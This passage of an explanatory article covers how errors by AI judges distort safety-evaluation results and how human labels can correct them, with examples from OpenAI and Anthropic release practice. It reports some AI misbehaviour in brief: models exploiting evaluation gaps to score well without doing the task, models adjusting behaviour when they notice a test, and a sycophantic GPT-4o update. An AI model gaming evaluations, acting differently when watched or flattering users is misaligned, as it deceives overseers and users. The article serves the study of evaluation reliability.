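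A larger test would make this mistake harder to spot. With 1,000 transcripts, the 95% interval for B's observed rate runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%, so a careful reviewer would call the result too close to decide. With 100,000 transcripts, the interval narrows to between 3.7% and 3.9%, and the reviewer would be confident that B is below the limit, although its true rate is still 4.5%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which transcripts were sampled, and many studies don't report even that. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

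Because of false alarms, model A would show a failure rate of 3% even if it never failed, so it could never pass this test if the limit were 2%. False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halved A's true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate would fall only from 4.5% to 3.8%, and the safety team might conclude that its work had achieved little.

Reading the transcripts that the judge failed takes little work, and it would show that 29 of A's 45 fails were false alarms, compared with 2 of B's 38. Counting only the confirmed failures gives 1.6% for A and 3.6% for B, which ranks the models correctly. B would still be approved for release, because nobody would have read the nine real failures that the judge passed. People also have to label some of the passes to estimate the true rate.

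### Decisions about the test that change the judge's errors

The earlier experiments with apologies and formatting showed that a model's style can affect a judge's verdicts. The developer's decisions about how to run a test can affect them too, including how many rules to give the judge at once. A company's rules for its models can run to dozens of pages, and checking 100 rules separately takes 100 judge calls per transcript, so it is tempting to give the judge the whole document in one call.

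*Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges are more lenient when they are given a rule as part of a larger set than when they are given it alone. In one example, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI answered that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without telling the user to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it was given OpenAI's full Model Spec, which includes the same rule.

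Every judge tested became more inconsistent as the set of rules grew, and nearly all the inconsistencies were lenient. Asking the judge for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but training the judge and making the rules clearer did. Inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is right, since a judge could be too strict when it sees only one rule. But if the leniency comes from missed violations, it could change a release decision. Suppose a model truly breaks a rule 6% of the time and the judge's false-positive rate is 0.2%. If the judge's sensitivity is 80% with the single rule and 60% with the full set, the observed rate falls from 5.0% to 3.8%, and the model passes a 4% limit.

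Developers also have to decide whether to test single answers or whole conversations. Anthropic recommends whole conversations, because a model that refuses a harmful request at first may give in after several follow-up questions. In the company's own simulations, one inappropriate response at any point fails the model, according to Business Standard. This catches failures that a single-question test can't, but it can also produce more false alarms. If a judge grades each response separately, wrongly fails 0.5% of acceptable ones and makes its errors independently, it will fail about 4.9% of acceptable ten-response conversations. A developer that kept its old 4% limit would hold back a model that never misbehaves. A judge that reads the conversation once and gives one verdict avoids this buildup of errors, though it may overlook a brief failure in a long transcript.

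The rubric can also be wrong even when the judge applies it perfectly. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refused every question would get an excellent score without directing anyone to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The developer then needs the judge's error rates for both measures, because a judge that treats any hint of caution as a refusal would make the model look safer on the first measure and less helpful on the second.

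### Safety Under Scaffolding

Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to a model and grade its answer. But customers often use the model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines the work of several copies of the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much scaffolds change measured safety and found that how the answers were collected and graded mattered more on average.

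The main experiment tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, in versions available in February 2026. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 graded answers in total. In the ReAct scaffold, a model alternates between reasoning and actions. In the multi-agent scaffold, several model calls work on the same question. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, gives these to separate model calls and combines their answers. Gringras publicly registered the plan before the experiment, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

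ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as practically no change. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The question format seems to be part of the cause. When map-reduce broke up a multiple-choice question, it usually did not pass the answer options to the workers, so they answered as if the question were open-ended. The final call then had to convert their replies into one of the options.

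Gringras therefore compared the two formats directly in a separate experiment with five models and 4,400 answers. Software extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. The table shows how the score changed when the same questions became open-ended.

| Benchmark | Change in score without answer options |
|---|---:|
| Sycophancy | +19.6 points |
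| BBQ, social bias | +4.8 points |
| AI factual recall | −1.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| MMLU, general knowledge | −9.2 points |

One model scored 90% on a bias benchmark when given the answer options and could score 99% without them. Removing the options could therefore cut its failure rate from 10% to 1%, enough to turn a fail into a pass if the limit were 4%.

By comparison, a scaffold that kept the question whole had almost no effect. With answer options, the models gave an acceptable answer on 772 of 1,100 items whether or not they used that scaffold. Without options, they did so on 843 items when answering directly and 837 when using the scaffold.

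Because the grader changed along with the format, the experiment can't separate the judge's errors from changes in the models' answers. A model may give fewer biased answers when it isn't offered a stereotyped option, but the judge may also have missed biased answers in free text. If a model's behaviour didn't change and the judge caught only one biased answer in ten, a true failure rate of 10% would also appear as 1%. Gringras treats the gaps as differences between whole measurement methods and doesn't claim that any one method gives the model's real level of safety. Having people grade a sample of the open-ended answers would show how much of each gap comes from the judge.

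In a separate check that changed only the grader, Gringras regraded existing answers with a simple classifier that looks for words typical of a refusal. Using this classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A developer could therefore change its conclusion about a model by switching graders, without running the model again. Two good AI judges might disagree less, because a keyword classifier is a cruder tool than an AI judge.

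Averages also hid opposite effects. With the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A developer that tested the models directly and then released them inside this scaffold would have overestimated Opus 4.6's score and underestimated Llama 4's.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single safety score would be if a developer averaged the four benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The study covered so few models and benchmarks that the score could be almost useless or very good. Gringras sensibly concludes that a developer shouldn't base a release decision on one combined number, though the result doesn't prove that every such number is unreliable.

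Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Automated grading and a shared code path for all the models reduce the risk of favouritism, and the map-reduce result held when Gringras excluded Opus. The benchmarks cover fairly mild faults, so format may matter more or less in tests for sabotage or dangerous capabilities.

### What developers do with the results

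Real release decisions are less mechanical than applying a 4% limit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This gives people several chances to question a bad number, but only if they know how the judge produced it.

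The framework's thresholds also concern what a model can do. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. In a capability test the judge looks for successful attempts, so its misses make the model seem less dangerous. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a higher risk level at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. A model truly succeeds on 55%, but the judge recognises only 85% of its successes and never counts a failed attempt as a success. The observed rate is 47%, so the developer doesn't apply the stricter safeguards. For tasks such as capturing a hidden password, software can check the result instead, which avoids this problem. A judge is more likely to be needed when the task is to write a plausible plan for an attack.

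The thresholds can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI described the original framework, most of which dates from December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a full, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. In November, it said it now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases.

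A judge's error rates would fit naturally in a safety case, which has to include reasons to trust each piece of evidence. If the safety case reports a failure rate of 3.8% but omits the judge's sensitivity, readers can't tell whether the true rate is closer to 4% or 8%.

In December, OpenAI described three ways to measure alignment: fixed tests, monitoring of real activity, and adversarial audits. In the audits, AI agents search for misbehaviour that ordinary use and fixed tests don't reveal. Their findings depend on their methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the misbehaviour occurs in practice. A developer therefore can't compare an audit's results with a limit such as 4%, though a single serious finding may justify delaying a release.

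OpenAI also warns about evaluation awareness, which is when a model notices signs of an artificial test and adjusts its behaviour. Even a perfect judge can't correct for this, because the behaviour it grades differs from the behaviour customers will see. The test can make a problem look worse than it is, as well as better. In recent OpenAI research, for example, models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

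Outsiders usually have to interpret published results without the details behind them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that developers' system cards can contain little detail about how the company reached its results. Ulurmak and Kurban add that developers use different judges, reporting rules and limits on the number of attack attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 9.6%, so two developers could publish very different rates for equally safe models if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten.

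An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, shows which comparisons are vulnerable to judge errors. The test measured how often models exploited gaps in an evaluation to get a high score without doing the assigned task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

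If an AI judge graded the runs, a difference of about 3.3 points between its false-positive rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 could produce the whole gap between them. The test had only 25 scenarios, so if each counted equally, a judge that consistently misread what Opus did in one of them would add about 4 points to Opus's rate. Judge errors are a far less likely explanation for the gap between Opus and Grok, since the judge would have to wrongly fail almost half of Grok's acceptable runs. The results are therefore fairly good evidence of which models did badly, but much weaker evidence of how the top models rank.

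The same reasoning applies when a developer holds a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. To tell whether such a model resembles model A or is truly dangerous, a reviewer needs to know how often the judge was wrong about that model's transcripts, which the judge's average error rate across all models would not show.

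Anthropic also has its own models rate how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The same formula applies if *r* is the share of research that Claude truly leads. If the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%, a true share of 1% would appear as 3.8%, and a true share of 40% would appear as 34%. The early figures would be too high and the later ones too low, so the index would understate the growth. If Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer Claude model partway through, a change in the judge's standards could also look like a change in the research. There is also a risk of self-preference, because Claude models would be rating the contribution of their own family.

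Evidence about how well models judge research is limited. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Business Standard reports that the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Deciding who led a project is a different and perhaps easier task than judging a proposal's quality. Still, 60% agreement is a weak basis for trusting a model's judgement of research without checking it, particularly if each case offered only two choices, because guessing would then give 50%.

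### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A developer can also let good test results outweigh the concerns of people who have noticed a problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay by a critic of the company, attributes the behaviour to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

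OpenAI published its own account in early May. Its tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite these doubts and released the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so their sensitivity to this fault was zero.

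The case is relevant because the reward and the test overlapped. It isn't evidence that an AI judge failed, since the new training signal came from users. Users reward flattery with a thumbs-up and are also likely to prefer a flattering model when they try two versions. If a developer trains on users' approval and then measures users' approval, its scores will improve whether the model has become more useful or just more agreeable. The same could happen if the developer used one AI judge for both the reward and the release test.

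The testers' doubts were also harder to weigh than the numbers, because "slightly off" has no percentage or sample size. A group deciding whether to release a model may find a favourable chart more persuasive. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such qualitative warnings block a release even when the measurements looked good. Once a tester has described a problem, a developer could write it into a rubric and use an AI judge to measure how common it is, provided that the developer then checks the judge against the tester's own labels.

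### What evaluators and official guidance ask developers to disclose

Outside evaluators have no common standard for how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which covers the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest.

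One AEF-1 disclosure shows how little time an evaluator may have to check a judge. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Measuring a false-positive rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 transcripts that humans have labeled acceptable. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than 180 hours, or almost the whole four days for six people. An evaluator with so little time will probably have to trust the developer's figures for its judge, if the developer provides any.

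Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting each test's configuration so that others can reproduce the result. According to Business Standard, the company's reasons include the length and family biases described earlier, and the risk that a judge passes a harmful response because the response includes a warning.

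NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that study AI evaluation, published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency, and covers choosing objectives and designing and running a test. A post in a related series by the network's members, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

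For a test graded by an AI judge, meeting that standard means publishing the inputs to the formula. In the earlier example, the developer would name the judge model and its version, publish the rubric, and state whether the judge applied one rule at a time. The developer would also report the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for models A and B, with the number of human labels behind each figure. A single agreement score wouldn't be enough, because the judge agrees with people on about 98% of transcripts (96.7% of A's and 98.9% of B's) and still ranks the two models in the wrong order.

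Some of this information could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting outside evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's task is the most relevant to judges. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss and how to improve them. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see evaluation data, source code and monitoring systems. They would need this kind of access to regrade a sample of transcripts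 and measure a judge's errors themselves.

Outside evaluators may not be able to publish everything they find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. If OpenAI kept a judge's rubric secret under these terms, Apollo could at least tell readers that they can't check the rate that depended on it.

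## How far can human labels correct a judge?

A developer can't find a judge's bias by studying its verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that pairwise verdicts contain no information about how much of a judge's preference for, say, longer answers is due to quality and how much to presentation. A statistical method that separates the two without outside evidence relies on an assumption. The paper proposes testing that assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge, feature and task.

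Human labels can also correct a failure rate that a judge has measured. The methods differ in how many labels they need and in what must be the same across labelled and unlabelled transcripts.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The observed failure rate depends on the true rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. If a developer knows the other three numbers, it can solve for the true rate:

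true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Take model A from the release example, which truly failed 2% of the time. The judge caught 80% of its failures and wrongly failed 3% of its acceptable transcripts, so the observed rate was 4.54%. Subtracting 3 points for false alarms leaves 1.54%, and dividing by 0.77 to allow for missed failures gives 2%. (The subtraction removes slightly too much, because a real failure can't be a false alarm. Dividing by 0.77 instead of 0.80 makes up for this.)

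In practice, the developer has to estimate the two error rates from transcripts that people have labelled. Suppose people label 200 acceptable transcripts, of which the judge flags 6, and 50 bad ones, of which it flags 40. Six false alarms are a weak basis for the 3% false-positive rate. If the real rate were 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 3.3%, and if it were 4%, the corrected rate would be 0.7%. At 5%, the formula gives a negative number. Errors in the sensitivity estimate matter much less here. A sensitivity of 70% would give a corrected rate of 2.3%, and 90% would give 1.8%.

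Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the 95% interval. Let *p* be the observed rate among *n* transcripts, *r* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. If people labelled *a* acceptable transcripts and *b* bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*a* + *r*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*b*] / (*s* − *f*)².

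The table applies this to model A, without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add.

| Transcripts the judge grades | Acceptable transcripts labelled | Bad transcripts labelled | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | error rates known exactly | error rates known exactly | 0.3% to 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 0% to 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 50 | 0% to 5.0% |
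| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 1.0% to 3.0% |

With only 250 labels, the developer can't tell whether model A meets the 4% limit, even if the judge grades 100,000 transcripts. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. For model A, the formula gives a split of about 21 acceptable transcripts for every bad one.

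In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on raw judge scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for one of two answers from anonymous models. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

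The labels may be more useful without the judge. If people read a random 250 of model A's own transcripts and counted the failures, the interval would be about 0.3% to 3.7%, compared with 0% to 5.5% if the same number of labels were used to measure the judge's errors. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad transcripts has to be right about 98% of the time to beat human labelling at a failure rate of 2%. None of the seven judges they checked on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for that task, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is worth using depends on the task.

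The correction therefore makes most sense when a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and use them for many models.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate. People label a random sample of the tested model's transcripts, and the judge grades both this sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

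judge's failure rate on the large set + (human failure rate − judge's failure rate) on the labelled sample.

Suppose a judge marks 6% of 10,000 transcripts as failures. People label another 200 transcripts and find 10 failures. The judge flags 12 of the same 200, including 8 of the real failures, so it disagrees with the people on 6 transcripts, or 3%. The human failure rate on these transcripts is 5%, which is 1 point below the judge's 6%. Subtracting that point from the judge's 6% on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

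The 200 human labels alone could also have given the 5% estimate, but adding the judge makes it more precise. With human labels alone, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 points. With the judge, most of the uncertainty comes from the gap, which is zero wherever the person and the judge agree, so its standard error is only about √(0.03 / 200), or 1.2 points. People would have to label a little over 300 transcripts to get the same precision without the judge, so the method saves roughly a third of the labels.

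A judge that usually agrees with people can still make the estimate less precise. Model A's judge disagrees with people on only 3.3% of transcripts, but Model A fails on even fewer. With 200 human labels, the standard error is about 1.0 point using the labels alone and 1.3 points when the judge is added.

The usual remedy, a version called PPI++, weights the judge's contribution according to how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best weight, the judge never makes the estimate less precise than it would be with human labels alone. For model A, the best weight is about 0.35, which lowers the standard error to 0.85 points. In the earlier example, weighting lowers it from 1.2 to 1.1.

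The unweighted method works only if the labelled sample has the same mix of good and bad transcripts as the rest. If half of the labelled transcripts were bad, for instance because people had collected known incidents, model A's judge would flag 41.5% of them, leaving a gap of +8.5 points. The method would then report a failure rate of 13% for a model that fails 2% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen estimate can use a sample with a different mix, because sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common failures are. It only requires those two rates to be the same in both sets.

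### Error rates measured on another model

That requirement is often not met when a developer uses one model's labels to correct another's score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference with Mistral Large as the judge.

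| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference (PPI++), separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both scores with the same error rates more than doubled its apparent lead. Correcting each score with its own error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated the difference, and its interval didn't contain the true value, even with twice as many labels.

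The cause is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A value of 0 would mean that the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator.

Fiedler recommends measuring this denominator separately for each model and not sharing error rates if the two values clearly differ. That check would have caught the biology case, but it would have missed the problem on the mathematics questions. There, the difference between the two values was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. The check also requires labels for every model, which cancels much of the saving from sharing error rates. A developer can reuse a judge's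 error rates with more confidence once it has found that they are stable across a group of models.

These results come from two small models and difficult exam questions, so the errors may be smaller in an ordinary safety test. But safety teams often want to compare a new model with its predecessor, and a new model may write differently enough to change the judge's error rates, as models A and B did in the release example.

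Error rates can also go out of date when the judge or the traffic changes. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate for model A rises from 3% to 5% while the model's true failure rate stays at 2%. The observed failure rate becomes 6.5%, and a developer who still uses the old error rates would correct it to 4.5%. Model A would then fail a test with a 4% limit even though it hasn't changed.

### Bounds on the judge's errors

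When labels are scarce, a developer can get a steadier estimate by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. Within those limits, the method picks the values for the model's failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's false-positive rate that make the observed results most probable.

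The method works in three steps:

1. Count the human-labelled transcripts in four groups: bad and flagged, bad and passed, acceptable and flagged, acceptable and passed. Then count how many of the remaining transcripts the judge flagged and how many it passed.
2. Use the human labels to calculate a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate. By default, each is a 75% credible interval, which means that the true value has a 75% chance of being inside it, given the labels and no earlier preference for any value.
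3. Find the failure rate and the two error rates that best explain all six counts, with both error rates kept inside their ranges.

Suppose people label 100 transcripts, and the judge flags 4 of the 5 bad ones and 3 of the 95 acceptable ones. The judge's sensitivity is then likely to be about 52% to 89%, and its false-positive rate about 2.0% to 6.5%. If the judge flags far more of the remaining transcripts than these rates would lead us to expect, the method has to attribute some of the excess to a higher failure rate, because a false-positive rate of, say, 12% is well outside the range. More labels narrow both ranges.

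This reduces random variation but can introduce bias, because each true error rate has a one in four chance of being outside its range. Shen and colleagues prove that if a developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias remains however much data it collects. Errors in the assumed false-positive rate matter most when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 2%, an error of one percentage point in that rate causes 49 times as much bias as the same error in sensitivity. The proof doesn't cover ranges, or the use of the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the model.

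In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) was up to about 9% lower than that of the best comparable methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more labels. A version that grouped transcripts by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, roughly equivalent to 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. They are useful, but they reduce the number of labels needed only modestly.

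### Which transcripts should people label?

The gain from grouping transcripts suggests that developers should also choose carefully which transcripts people read. When failures are rare, a random sample contains few of them. If people label 400 randomly chosen transcripts from model A, they will find about 8 failures, which is too few to measure the judge's sensitivity with any precision or to find out what kinds of failures it misses.

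The judge can make the search more efficient. Out of 10,000 transcripts from model A, it flags 454, of which 160 are real failures, and passes 9,546, of which 40 are real failures. Suppose people label 200 random flags and 200 random passes. They will find about 70 failures among the flags and perhaps one among the passes. The developer then weights each group by its true size:

4.54% × 70/200 + 95.46% × 1/200 = 2.1%.

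The standard error is about 0.46 points, compared with 0.70 for 400 labels chosen at random. People would have to read and label about 900 randomly chosen transcripts to get the same standard error.

The passes are still the weakest part of the estimate. There is a 43% chance that the 200 passes contain no failures, and each failure that people find there raises the estimate by almost half a percentage point. If a developer skipped the passes because reading them seemed unproductive, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because every failure in the sample would be one it had caught.

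*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses items for people to label in order to estimate how closely a judge's ratings follow human ratings. Several other models first rate every item, and the method calculates how well the judge's ratings correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the labeling budget allows and picks the one whose correlation is closest to that of the full collection. People label only that subset.

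With 5 to 50 labels, this method reduced the average error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% across 75 combinations of judge and rating task. It matched the accuracy of random selection with about a third fewer labels. For one medical dataset, Unell and colleagues estimate that 25 labels could replace 50, saving about $1,042 if an expert's time costs $500 an hour.

A developer who uses Metric Match once can expect only a small benefit over random selection. Its average error was lower in 84% of comparisons, but it was closer to the truth in only 54% of single trials, and in about half of them with 50 labels. The method also works only if subsets that represent agreement between models well also represent agreement with people well. If the judge and the other models share a blind spot, their ratings give no reason to include the items that would reveal it. Because the method estimates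 a correlation rather than a failure rate, it can help a developer choose a judge but can't correct a safety score.

### The factor-of-two limit

When a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any correction method, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of transcripts.

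The proof applies under these conditions:

- The human labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no.
- People label a random sample.
- The correction method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. In a safety test, the model's success rate is its share of acceptable transcripts.

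The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The judge can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*² can't be more than one half under these conditions.

Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 transcripts and the judge makes 20 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 20 failures and raises 20 false alarms. Even then, only half of its flags are right. The squared correlation is 0.49, so each human label gives as much information as 1.96 labels would without the judge. If some of the 20 mistakes were misses, the saving would be smaller. Model A's judge has a squared correlation of only 0.27, so each label gives as much information as about 1.37 would without the judge, and the developer needs 27% fewer labels.

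This is a serious limit for safety tests because good models rarely fail. If a model behaves acceptably in 99.5% of transcripts, a judge must agree with people more than 99.5% of the time before it can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels. If a judge flagged 2% of model A's transcripts at random, matching the model's true failure rate, it would agree with people 96% of the time and report the correct failure rate on average, but its verdicts wouldn't help identify which transcripts failed.

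The limit rises if the judge is better than the model it judges. With weighted prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each human label worth up to four labels. Judging can be much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has an answer key. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helps somewhat. The saving can be larger when people don't label a random sample, as in the example with 200 flags and 200 passes. But in tests of leading models, Dorner and colleagues found that grouping transcripts rarely let a judge more than double the value of human labels.

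Actual savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU exam questions, yes-or-no verdicts from the leading models of 2024 made each human label worth more than two labels used without a judge only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts made each label worth nearly two for some models, but never more than two. Newer judges may do better on those tasks, but the proof still holds. A developer testing its strongest model with an equally strong judge should expect to need at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge.

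All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Where people disagree about what counts as a failure, the correction moves the estimate towards the labellers' standard, and a different group of labellers might produce a different corrected rate.

### Single alerts and rewards

Correcting an average doesn't correct the individual verdicts it was computed from. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, model A's developer knows that the model's failure rate is about 2%, but 29 of the judge's 45 flags per 1,000 transcripts are still false alarms. A responder who receives a flag knows that it has about a 35% chance of being real, but still has to read the transcript to find out whether it is. The correction also doesn't identify the four failures that the judge missed.

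The correction is no more useful for a reward. A developer could apply the formula to each verdict before training, using the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge passes. With the earlier figures of 95% and 10%, a pass would be worth 1.06 instead of 1, and a fail −0.12 instead of 0. These rewards would have the right average. But GRPO, the training method described earlier, rescales rewards within each group of answers. In the earlier group of eight answers with three passes, each pass would still have an advantage of +1.29 and each fail −0.77, so the correction would not change what the model learns.
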